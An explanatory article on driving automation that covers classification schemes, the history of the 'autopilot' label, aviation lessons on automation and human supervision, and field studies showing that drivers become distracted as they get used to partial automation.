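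Koopman (2021), in *Vehicle Automation Modes emphasize the responsibilities of a self-driving vehicle user*, proposes four modes: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous. He means them to complement the SAE levels, which he considers an engineer's view of the car. The word "supervised" usefully describes the driver's job.

Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz divide systems into eyes-on/hands-on, eyes-on/hands-off, eyes-off/hands-off and no driver. Their scheme separates the city system, which is eyes-on/hands-off, from one that needs hands on the wheel. The third category merges Levels 3 and 4, but only for cars that can stop safely on the hard shoulder, rather than in a live lane, if the driver does not respond. This deals with much of Inagaki's objection, although Mobileye has a commercial interest in the categories because it sells an eyes-on/hands-off system.

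In Britain, the categories have legal force. Part 1 of the 2024 Act, *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024), sets out a "self-driving test". The maker must intend the vehicle to travel "autonomously" using a particular feature, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The assessment depends on the location and circumstances, much as an operational design domain does.

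If a car passes the test and the authorities approve it, the law can treat the person in the driver's seat as a "user-in-charge". Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines this as someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while an authorised feature is engaged. Under section 47, that person generally commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* describes exceptions, such as using a vehicle in a dangerous state. A car that needs nobody in the driving seat must instead have a licensed operator to oversee it.

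The city system fails the self-driving test because someone has to watch it. Its user is an ordinary driver and gets no immunity, even if the car has driven perfectly for a year.

| Scheme | Where the city system falls | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Level 2 | Whether hands may leave the wheel, and how capable the system is |
| BASt | Assisted mode | The same |
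| Mobileye | Eyes-on/hands-off | How often the driver will have to step in |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Not self-driving, so the person is the driver | Any distinction between kinds of driver assistance |

All four schemes require the driver to watch, which is the most important point. BASt's is probably the hardest for a driver to misread. Mobileye's gives more detail, but its name for the city system also presents letting go of the wheel as a benefit.

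Unlike the SAE levels, the British test combines the maker's intention with a check on what the vehicle can do. A maker cannot qualify a car simply by declaring that it needs no supervision, but it can still keep a capable car out of the scheme by telling drivers to supervise it.

The alternatives cause their own confusion because they define "autonomous" differently. Under the British definition, a car can travel autonomously with a person on call to take over. BASt would call such a car automated, and keeps "autonomous" for cars whose occupants are all passengers. SAE avoids the word.

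### The levels in use in 2025 and 2026

The new categories have not replaced the level numbers. Mobileye's *Level 3 autonomy explained* uses "Level 3" and "hands-off/eyes-off" side by side. When carmakers retreated from conditional automation in 2026, the public also heard it described as "Level 3".

*Levels of Automation*, a public chart from the American regulator NHTSA, keeps SAE's numbers but calls Level 2 "additional driver assistance". It also adds a short statement of the person's role, such as "You drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "system drives, you ride" at Level 4.

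Britain's user-in-charge has yet to be tried at scale. The government aims to put the full scheme into operation in 2027, according to Carrilho's summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026. The Act also creates offences to stop companies from marketing driver assistance as self-driving.

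## Where does the comparison with pilots come from, and what does it claim?

The pilot analogy is the claim that a driver using automation stands to the car as a pilot using an autopilot stands to the aircraft. People draw at least three different conclusions from it:

- Autopilots helped to make flying safe, so they will make driving safe too.
- Pilots lost track of what their automation was doing, so drivers will as well.
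- Airlines teach pilots how to work with automation, so somebody should teach drivers.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. The first and last are even in tension, because if training made automated flying safe, similar automation might not bring the same benefit to cars with untrained drivers.

### A borrowed word

In 1958 Chrysler sold an early cruise control called "Auto-Pilot" as an option for about $86. The driver dialled a speed and pressed a button, and an electric motor worked the accelerator until the driver touched the brake. In *What It's Like to Drive an Auto-Pilot Car*, Rowsome (1958) describes a 4,000-mile trip with one for the magazine Popular Science. On the New Jersey turnpike, set to 60 mph, the car covered 76 miles in 76 minutes and 13 seconds.

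Some safety experts already worried that a driver with nothing to do but steer would fall into a trance. Rowsome disagreed, because handing a familiar job to a machine made him slightly uneasy, and the unease lasted for thousands of miles. This was only one driver's impression, and he still had to steer. He also noticed that he had been anticipating the road when he worked the accelerator himself. The Auto-Pilot responded only to the car's speed, whereas drivers press the accelerator before a hill slows the car and ease off near the top, where they can't see as far ahead.

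Carmakers took up the word again in 2013, as they began to promise cars that would steer themselves. *Haftung Eine Frage der Perspektive*, a handout for a conference on technology law in Würzburg, lists industry statements from that year. In January, Audi's Ricky Hudi promised an Audi "Autopilot" before the end of the decade. In September, Ralf Herrtwich of Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, predicted an "Autobahnpilot" by the same date.

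Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made the comparison with aircraft explicit that May. Newsday reported that he told an interviewer he preferred the word "autopilot" to "self-driving". He said an autopilot was "a good thing to have in planes" and that cars should have one too, according to The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk is in talks with Google* (2013).

Tesla's Autopilot arrived in October 2015. Fehrenbacher (2015) reported in *These are Tesla's new autopilot features* that it would steer, change lanes on highways and parallel park. In its announcement, Tesla compared Autopilot to "the systems that airplane pilots use when conditions are clear" and said that the driver was still responsible (reprinted in CAR magazine's *Look, no hands! Tesla's Autopilot mode is here*). A year later, when Germany objected to the name, Tesla replied that aerospace had used the term for decades to mean a support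 system under a human pilot's "direct supervision" (quoted in Electrek, 2016).

Tesla was right about what an aircraft autopilot does. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) handbook for pilots describes it in similarly modest terms, according to InsideHook's *The Controversy Over Tesla Autopilot, Explained*. But Alex Roy, who took flying lessons to investigate the comparison, writes in The Drive's *What Automotive Must Learn From Aviation* that anyone but a pilot will say an autopilot does everything. Roy also lists similar names from other carmakers, including Mercedes's Drive Pilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Audi's Piloted Driving.

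Audi's use of the comparison was ambiguous. Thomas Müller, who led its work on driver assistance, says in Silicon UK's *Piloted Driving 'Can Improve Whole Automotive Ecosystem', Says Audi* that "in our vision of piloted driving, you always have a pilot." He also said he wanted car travel to become more like a long-haul flight, on which people can relax, watch something or catch up on work, but the people who do that on a flight are the passengers. Audi's *Piloted driving* defines the term as a system doing the complete driving task for a limited time, which is closer to conditional automation than to a system the driver has to supervise.

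Britta Seeger, Mercedes's head of sales, said in April 2017 that the company had begun calling its features "assistance systems" instead of "auto pilot" so that customers would not think the car was driving (Charlwood, 2017, *Why Mercedes-Benz has ditched 'auto pilot'*).

### The reassuring version

The argument that autopilots will make driving safer applies even to cars that still need a driver. According to HotHardware's *German Government Asks Tesla To Stop Using Misleading Autopilot Terminology*, Tesla told Reuters in 2016 that its system, "when used properly", reduced the driver's workload and provided "an added layer of safety", just as in an aircraft. Roy similarly argues that autopilots make flying safer indirectly, by leaving pilots with less to do.

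In *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire* (1996), Stanton and Marsden laid out the argument in more detail, although they were wary of it. They took aviation as the basic model for automating cars. They listed 27 mistakes that drivers report making, from missing a motorway exit to failing to see a pedestrian step out, and found a possible technical remedy for each. If driver error plays a part in most crashes, a machine that prevents those errors should prevent many of the crashes.

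Stanton and Marsden thought this argument was too quick to apply the experience of aircraft to cars. Overloaded people do perform worse, but Stanton and Marsden found little evidence that drivers are close to overload except in unusual circumstances. They saw automation as an "operational necessity" in airliners but an optional extra in cars. They also suggested that drivers who feel safer may take more risks, though they relied on a controversial theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk constant.

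### Four problems from the cockpit

Stanton and Marsden are better known for their warning. They reviewed accidents and incidents from aviation and identified four problems that they expected to recur in cars:

- **Benefits fall short.** Automation had relieved pilots of work mainly during the cruise, when they already had little to do, and added to what they had to take in during take-off and landing. In a car, too, it might make the easy parts of driving boring and the difficult parts harder.
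- **Reliability causes trouble, whether it is low or high.** People stop using a device that keeps failing. An intermittent fault may stay hidden until a critical moment. If a device has worked well for years, people depend on it too much, and a driver might use adaptive cruise control on roads it was not designed for.
- **Skills fade.** Drivers who no longer practise a task may do it badly when the system hands it back.
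- **Designs invite mistakes.** A driver might set the wrong speed or following distance, or believe that the system is in one mode when it is in another.

More than twenty years later, Stanton returned to the list in *Thematic Issue*, an editorial for a set of papers on automated driving, and wrote that all four predictions had come true. Stanton cited two fatal crashes as recent proof, one involving a Tesla and the other an Uber test car, but two crashes are too few to establish all four predictions. The editorial also summarises a paper in which Banks and colleagues match the pilot flying to the driver driving, the pilot monitoring to the driver monitoring, and the pilot not flying to the driver not driving. A driver using partial automation is in the monitoring role, and the accidents that worried Stanton and Marsden often began with a failure of monitoring.

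### Miami, 1972

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami when its crew suspected a problem with the nose landing gear. They broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades on autopilot while they tried to work out what was wrong. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Aircraft Accident Report. Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida* that all three crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit became engrossed in the fault.

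Meanwhile the aircraft began to descend. According to the pilots' website Code7700, a push of about 15 pounds on the L-1011's control wheel could stop the autopilot from controlling pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, while it continued to control direction. An accidental nudge could therefore stop the autopilot from controlling height without switching it off entirely. Nobody noticed the descent in time. The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two survivors died later.

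This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the crew failed to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. A fault in the system that indicates the position of the landing gear had distracted them. FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* also criticises how the crew divided their duties, since everyone was working on the fault and no one was watching the flight path. Engineers call such operators "out of the loop", meaning they have lost track of the situation because a machine has been doing the work.

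A pilot who is watching the instruments can also be misled. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, about 300 miles from San Francisco. The crew left the autopilot on while they tried to restart the engine. According to Stanton and Marsden, investigators found that the autopilot had masked the start of a loss of control. The aircraft rolled to the right and dived, and the crew did not regain stable flight until 9,500 feet.

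### Backups that became the first line of defence

Aircraft designers added alarms as a "second line of defence", to catch a missed checklist step or a departure from the correct height. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher whom Stanton and Marsden quote, noticed that after the alarms had worked reliably for years, crews began to treat them as their main way of finding out that something was wrong.

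Relying on the alarm instead of checking removes the safety margin that the alarm was supposed to add. A crew that checks the wing flaps before take-off and has a working alarm has two chances to catch a mistake, but only one if it skips the check. In 1988 a Delta Air Lines crew took off from Dallas–Fort Worth without setting the flaps, and an intermittent fault kept the warning system silent. The aircraft crashed moments later, killing fourteen people.

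The opposite failure can happen with the same kind of equipment. Early ground-proximity warning systems, which alert a crew to rising terrain, gave so many false alarms that they interfered with pilots' work. Designers have to make an alarm reliable enough for people to believe it, without encouraging them to stop checking for themselves.

### Fading skill

Stanton and Marsden offer weaker evidence on skill. They cite the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife, which Spanish investigators blamed partly on the KLM captain's lack of recent experience on airline routes. But he was a senior training officer, and his work as an instructor explains that gap better than automation does.

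Their more relevant case is an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990, killing more than ninety people. A trainee had left the flight director, an aid that shows pilots how to steer, on in the wrong mode, and the crew realised too late. But the crash suggests a lack of training on new equipment more than the loss of an old skill.

The general worry extends beyond these two accidents. Stanton and Marsden report that some crews periodically switched the automation off to keep in practice and to relieve boredom on long flights. They ask how drivers who no longer do a task themselves could be expected to take it over properly when the automation cannot cope.

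### Nagoya, 1994, and mode confusion

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying by hand towards the runway at Nagoya, Japan. As the aircraft descended through 1,000 feet, he accidentally operated the lever that starts a go-around, in which a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its approach path. He pushed the control column forward to bring it back down, according to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*.

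The crew then engaged the autopilot while the aircraft was still in go-around mode. An airliner's tail has a horizontal stabiliser with smaller elevators hinged to it, and both can tilt the nose up or down. The control column moves the elevators. As the pilots used the elevators to push the nose down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to push it up, cancelling their effort.

A device to prevent stalling then added full power, which raised the nose further. The nose reached an angle of about 40 degrees, and the aircraft slowed to about 70 knots, stalled and crashed. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board, according to Young, Stanton and Harris in *Driving automation*. FlightGlobal reported that Japanese investigators blamed the design of the flight-control computer as well as the crew's errors and training.

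At Miami, a push on the wheel may have accidentally released the autopilot's hold, while at Nagoya pushing did not release the autopilot when the pilots needed it to. Making automation easier or harder to override is therefore not enough, because pilots also need to know what state the automation is in.

Mode confusion is a false belief about what the automation is currently set to do, and it can occur without a malfunction. Young and colleagues describe a crew that tells the autopilot to climb to a certain height and level off. If a pilot then asks for a faster climb, that instruction can cancel the first. The aircraft climbs as asked, but the crew may discover only after it passes the chosen height that it will no longer level off.

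The Nagoya crash was one of the accidents that prompted the FAA to examine how crews worked with automation. The agency's 1996 report found weaknesses in how crews managed the automation and how well they understood the situation. These weaknesses varied in degree but appeared across aircraft types, manufacturers and airlines.

Young and colleagues saw the same risk in a Honda system that offered plain cruise control, adaptive cruise control, and a third setting that also steered. The car could move between settings by itself, so a driver might rely on a protection that was no longer active. For example, if the car stops steering but keeps holding its speed, the driver may notice only when it starts to leave the lane.

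### Who has the final say?

Designers also have to decide whether a pilot can overrule the automation. In 2007, Young and colleagues compared how the two largest makers of airliners had handled this.

Airbus uses what it calls hard protection in its fly-by-wire aircraft, in which electronic signals carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The computer will not let the pilot stall the aircraft or pull more than 2.5 g, even in an emergency. If a pilot gets a collision warning and pulls back sharply in a panic, the system adds all the available power and limits the climb, because an aircraft that climbs steeply without more power soon stalls.

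Boeing chose soft protection for its 777. The controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

The 1985 dive of the China Airlines 747 shows why a pilot might want to exceed an aircraft's normal limits. The crew had to do so to recover, and a hard system would not have allowed it. Young and colleagues add that a hard system might have prevented the dive.

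Their argument against hard protection is that a computer can misjudge the situation. In 1988 an A320 flew low along a runway during an air show at Habsheim, in eastern France, and crashed into trees at the end of the runway. They say the computer treated the low pass as a landing and reduced engine power, so the pilot could not climb away in time. Official investigators put more of the blame on the crew, who had flown too low and too slowly and added power too late.

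Young and colleagues also counted accidents that had destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft over about twenty years, and judged which were related to automation:

| Maker | Related to automation | Not related | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Boeing | 3 | 10 | 13 |

They took this as some support for soft protection, but conceded that they had not allowed for how many aircraft of each type were flying or how often those aircraft took off and landed. A more basic problem is that the counts are too small, and match the two philosophies too loosely, to show which is safer. None of the thirteen Boeing accidents involved a 777, the aircraft they use to explain soft protection. The A300 that crashed at Nagoya is not in the table either, and it was not one of the fly-by-wire models they use to explain hard protection.

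### Hard and soft automation in cars

Cars already had both hard and soft automation. Anti-lock brakes and stability control are hard automation because they act on their own measurements of the car's motion and the driver cannot overrule them in the moment. Adaptive cruise control is soft because the driver can override it at any time by braking or accelerating.

Young and colleagues thought hard automation suited tasks in which the wider situation hardly matters. A locked wheel, for example, needs the same correction on almost any road. The right speed depends more on the situation. They imagined a driver who is halfway past a slow vehicle when another car appears coming towards them. The safest response may be to exceed the speed limit for a few seconds, but a hard speed limiter would prevent it.

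This is a fair objection to the design, but they give no estimate of how often it would happen. The study they were criticising had estimated that automatic speed limiters could prevent up to 37 per cent of injury accidents, and a few plausible exceptions do not cancel out that benefit. A less restrictive alternative was an accelerator pedal that became stiffer above the limit. It was rejected because drivers could press through the resistance, which is what the overtaking driver would need to do. Chrysler's 1958 Auto-Pilot had worked in much the same way when the driver used it as a speed warning.

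Soft automation does not guarantee a good partnership, since drivers can become inattentive even when they are free to overrule the system. Young and colleagues therefore proposed a third approach, in which designers treat the automation as a team member. On this view, a system with more power to act should also give the driver more information about what it is doing and what it will do next. In some cases it might advise instead of acting. For example, adaptive cruise control could use its radar to show drivers how soon they would reach the car in front, which people judge poorly, and leave the braking to them.

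### Teaching people to work with automation

The idea of teamwork came from aviation. After the Miami crash and a similar one at Portland, Oregon, in 1978, airlines developed crew resource management, which trains crews to divide work, communicate and make decisions together. The case for teaching drivers starts from the claim that this kind of training did more than the autopilot to make automated flying safe.

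A NASA researcher and a colleague made that case in 2019, using the record of American airline crashes. The crash rate fell steeply during the 1960s, as radar and jet engines spread, and then levelled off. Regulators required ground-proximity warnings in 1974 and collision warnings in 1993, but neither brought an immediate drop. In 1983, airlines began flying aircraft whose autopilots could follow large parts of a planned route. By 1996 about half the fleet had these autopilots, but the crash rate was no lower than in 1983.

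The rate then fell to near zero in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines were building research on people and automation into their training. The two researchers argue that little else changed in those years, with few further changes to cockpits, no changes to regulations, and no sudden shifts in who became a pilot. They conclude that the rate fell because crews were taught about the automation and about themselves.

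Airlines had first tried longer manuals. The manual for a Boeing 727 had 342 pages in 1970, a typical 757 manual had 1,500 in 1983, and the A320 manual has since reached about 2,700. No one could memorise that much, so researchers worked with pilots to find out what crews needed to know.

As part of the answer, pilots learned a simpler picture of how the automation works, so that they could predict what it would do next. They also learned about their own weaknesses, including how attention drifts when a machine is in control and how people react to false alarms. Airlines redefined the "pilot not flying" as the "pilot monitoring", with active duties, and pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement practised turning it off.

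Under the proposal, drivers would likewise learn, for instance, that mud can block the radar behind the grille and that a mattress on the roof can cover a camera. They would also learn why a hazard can appear too late for the system to respond. If the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle, adaptive cruise control needs time to detect that vehicle and may not stop in time.

Drivers would also decide in advance when and how to use the automation. One sensible rule is to leave it off when tired, because it tends to reduce attention further, though a drowsy driver may be tempted to let the car do more. Another is to choose where to rest one's feet, because drivers in one study tended to move theirs away from the brake, and sometimes underneath it.

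The researchers accept that drivers are chosen less carefully than pilots and get far less training, but they don't think this justifies teaching drivers nothing. They want lessons to cover general principles as well as the buttons in one model, since people also rent cars and borrow them from friends. Roy quotes Stephen Casner of NASA as saying, "Cars in 2017 equal airplanes in 1983."

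## Why is it hard to watch over a system that nearly always works?

Even a diligent person supervising a machine gets out of practice, loses concentration during a long watch, comes to rely on equipment that rarely fails, and can lose track of what is happening around the machine. Making the machine more reliable does not solve these problems and may make some of them worse.

### The work left over

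The best-known account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), concerns factories and power stations. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer gets practice from the easy ones.

Experienced operators can move an industrial process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while novices overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice after taking over. Something has probably also gone wrong with the process by then, so the operator has to take unusual actions. Bainbridge therefore argued that an operator who is taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload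 than average.

Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly must act on very little information. A driver who looks up from a phone likewise has perhaps a second or two to catch up.

A company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is working properly. This is hard because the person can't follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A driver can see that lane centring is keeping the car in its lane, but can't see whether the system has detected a stationary lorry ahead until the car slows down or fails to.

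Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747 in 1985. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought that faults that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

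In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene. Private drivers usually get hardly any training in using driving automation.

### A long watch

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watches. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally jumped twice as far. Participants had to press a key after each double jump, and within about half an hour they began to miss more of them. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

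Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge called it "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to watch effectively for much longer than that when very little happens. This is too strong, since Mackworth's watchers got worse at detecting signals but did not stop detecting them. Her practical conclusion, that a plant needs an alarm and should not depend on someone staring at a dial, is sounder. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

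A motorway is more varied than a blank dial, which might help a driver stay alert, but a good driving system makes mistakes far less often than Mackworth's pointer made double jumps. Experimenters have also found a vigilance decrement in a driving simulator, where people spent 40 minutes in a partially automated car, watching for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer hazards as the drive went on, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also found the work stressful, so supervising the car properly is not restful.

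### Steady reliability and complacency

A supervisor can also miss a failure because they have stopped checking for one. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults on a simple computer flight simulation. Each person used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. The participants knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had ten seconds to catch any fault it missed.

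Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and each person completed twelve blocks over four sessions. For some people, the computer caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5 per cent) or 9 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next.

People whose computer varied in reliability soon learned to supervise it well, and after the fourth block they detected more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Detection stayed low among people whose computer's reliability was constant. When the experimenters switched off the automatic fault detection for the last twenty minutes, this second group improved but still detected fewer faults than the first.

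The constant group did about equally badly at both levels of reliability. People stopped checking properly even when the computer missed seven faults out of sixteen. The experiment is therefore evidence that consistent reliability makes people complacent, but it doesn't show that higher reliability makes them more so. With only 24 people divided among the conditions, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Even the better computer failed far more often than a modern driving system does, so applying the result to cars requires a large extrapolation.

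Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people and the same kind of simulation. After about twenty minutes, people again detected far fewer failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

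This suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention. People with other work to do shift their attention away from the part that seems to work without them. A driver using partial automation is supposed to have no other work, but can easily find some, such as answering a message. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, adds that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

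### Losing track of the situation

A driver can be looking at the road and still be unprepared to drive. The engineer Mica Endsley uses the term "situation awareness" to mean noticing what is around, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. On a motorway, a driver might see a van in the next lane, realise that it is catching up with a slow lorry, and expect it to pull out. Someone who is steering and choosing a speed has to keep making such judgements, while someone who is only supervising the system can let them lapse without any immediate consequence.

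Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in 1995 with a navigation task that a computer program could do for people. When the program failed, those who had relied on it heavily took longer to decide and had understood less of the situation, because they had been receiving information passively instead of working with it.

Automation can also free people to think ahead. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler published an experiment in which they asked airline pilots what they were thinking about while flying a Boeing 747 simulator. With more automation, the pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as intended. But when everything was going to plan, their minds also wandered more often to matters unrelated to flying.

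Casner told Scientific American for *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* that pilots described having trouble following along with the automation, and that watching a system do well is "very tiring".

### Too little to do

Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed that a person's supply of attention shrinks when a task becomes easy and takes time to grow again. They call this malleable attentional resources theory. It differs from the common view that the supply is fixed, which implies that a car that steers itself leaves the driver with more attention for the road. According to Stanton, drivers respond slowly when automation fails because the demands of driving rise at once and their capacity to meet them takes time to catch up.

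Stanton describes a simulator experiment that seems to support the theory. Some drivers monitored the road while the car drove, and others played a game on a tablet. The players seemed better prepared to drive again, as long as they had enough time to switch. Playing games would still be unsafe under partial automation, because a player would miss any failure that came without a warning.

The theory is hard to reconcile with the finding that monitoring is stressful. If watching wears attention out, drivers need breaks or a simpler job, but if it lets attention shrink, they need more to do. Stanton's own editorial reports both that automation sharply reduces drivers' mental workload and that monitoring can be more demanding than driving by hand "if performed properly". That qualification may explain much of the conflict, since some drivers who find automation easy may not be monitoring it.

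### What happens when the system improves?

Young and Stanton argue in *To automate or not to automate* (2023) that automation causes the most trouble when it is almost reliable, because people depend on it and are then unprepared to take over. They quote the psychologist Peter Hancock's warning that people who rarely have to respond "will rarely respond when required".

Norman (2016), in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, likewise considers automation most dangerous just before it can do the whole job. He points out that even ordinary American driving involves only about one death per 100 million miles, so a supervisor will hardly ever have to prevent one.

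Simple arithmetic shows when they would be right. Suppose that a crash happens whenever the system fails and the driver misses the failure. Then:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures that the driver misses

The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the formula, and do not describe any real car.

| Miles between failures | Failures the driver misses | Miles between crashes |
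|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 500,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 25,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100,000 |

Suppose a self-driving system fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one failure in fifty, so the car crashes once every 50,000 miles. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable. If the driver stays just as watchful, crashes become ten times rarer. If the driver relaxes and misses one failure in five, the car still crashes once every 50,000 miles. If the driver misses two in five, it crashes twice as often as it did before the improvement.

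An improvement to the system reduces crashes if it cuts failures by a larger factor than it raises the driver's miss rate. A driver who starts by missing 2 per cent of failures can become at most fifty times worse, because nobody can miss more than 100 per cent. Any system more than fifty times as reliable as the first would be safer even with the driver asleep, as the last row shows. The danger lies between those two levels of reliability, where the system still needs supervision but fails too rarely to give the driver much reason to pay attention.

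Many real failures would do no harm even if the driver missed them, and those that remain after years of improvement may be the strangest and hardest to catch. More importantly, nobody has a good measurement of how quickly misses rise as systems improve. If a system fails once every 10,000 miles, many drivers would see about one failure a year, so researchers would have to follow a very large number of people to find out how many failures drivers miss.

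Young and Stanton conclude that designers should hold automation back until it can take over a task completely. They acknowledge the main objection, that imperfect automation could still prevent more crashes than it causes because human drivers also make mistakes. The formula cannot settle that argument, but it does show that judging a system requires knowing both how much inattention rises and how much less often the system fails.

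### Four weeks with a Volvo

Researchers cannot easily count missed failures on real roads, but they can film drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, ran trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system combined adaptive cruise control with lane centring and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

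Reagan, Teoh and colleagues followed ten people for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did these things about as often as in ordinary driving, or less often.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, then analysed three groups, a total of 29 people, including the original ten. They measured how much of the time each driver spent on distractions that needed both eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming:

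| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B were less distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, as might be expected with an unfamiliar system. In the next two weeks, their distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. Throughout the study, group C was distracted for about a third of the time it had the system on.

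The results from groups A and B support the idea that people grow complacent as they get used to a system, but they are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, group A used Pilot Assist for a total of one hour on the roads that the researchers analysed, and group B for about 36 minutes. With so little data, one or two drivers eating at the wheel could noticeably change the figures. Group C provided almost eight hours in the same period, so its high level of distraction is harder to dismiss.

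Unlike the other groups, Group C drove after two software updates, one of which made the lane centring work more continuously. The researchers had also recruited people for this group who did a lot of motorway driving, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggest that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may explain why this group was distracted so early. The trial cannot separate the effect of that driving from the effects of the updates and the training.

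Drivers also chose when to switch the system on. They may have used it mostly on easy stretches of road and saved phone calls and eating for those stretches, which would make Pilot Assist look more distracting than it was. Even so, by the end of the study all three groups were more distracted with it than without it. They drove by hand more than 60% of the time, so loss of practice is probably not yet the main problem for drivers like these.

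The most dramatic numbers from these trials are for hands-off driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now carries a correction saying that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. The 2024 paper shows a different comparison for group A. The odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were about 17 times those for manual driving in the same weeks, and between nine and ten times those for Pilot Assist at the start. Hands-off driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 per cent of the time in group A, while drivers in group B almost never took both hands off the wheel.

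A separate trial gave 14 people a Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that they triggered the car's first reminder to pay attention 26 per cent more often per 1,000 miles of Autopilot use in the fourth week than in the first. About half of all the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a reminder alone is a poor measure of inattention. But the cameras showed drivers looking away and doing other things more often around the time of the alerts.

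### Where drivers look

Drivers' glances are a more direct measure of supervision. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 non-emergency occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on ordinary highway trips. Before switching it off, drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time than they did afterwards, and made fewer driving-related glances, such as mirror checks. Their longest and most frequent glances away were down or towards the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 per cent of these lasted more than two seconds.

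Drivers did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer between glances. Usually nothing happens during a two-second glance away, so the glance does no harm.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a related study of 16 Tesla owners, examined whether attention drifts away gradually while Autopilot is on. Drivers instead changed their behaviour immediately after switching it on. They looked down and towards the centre of the dashboard more, and drove with their hands off the wheel more often.

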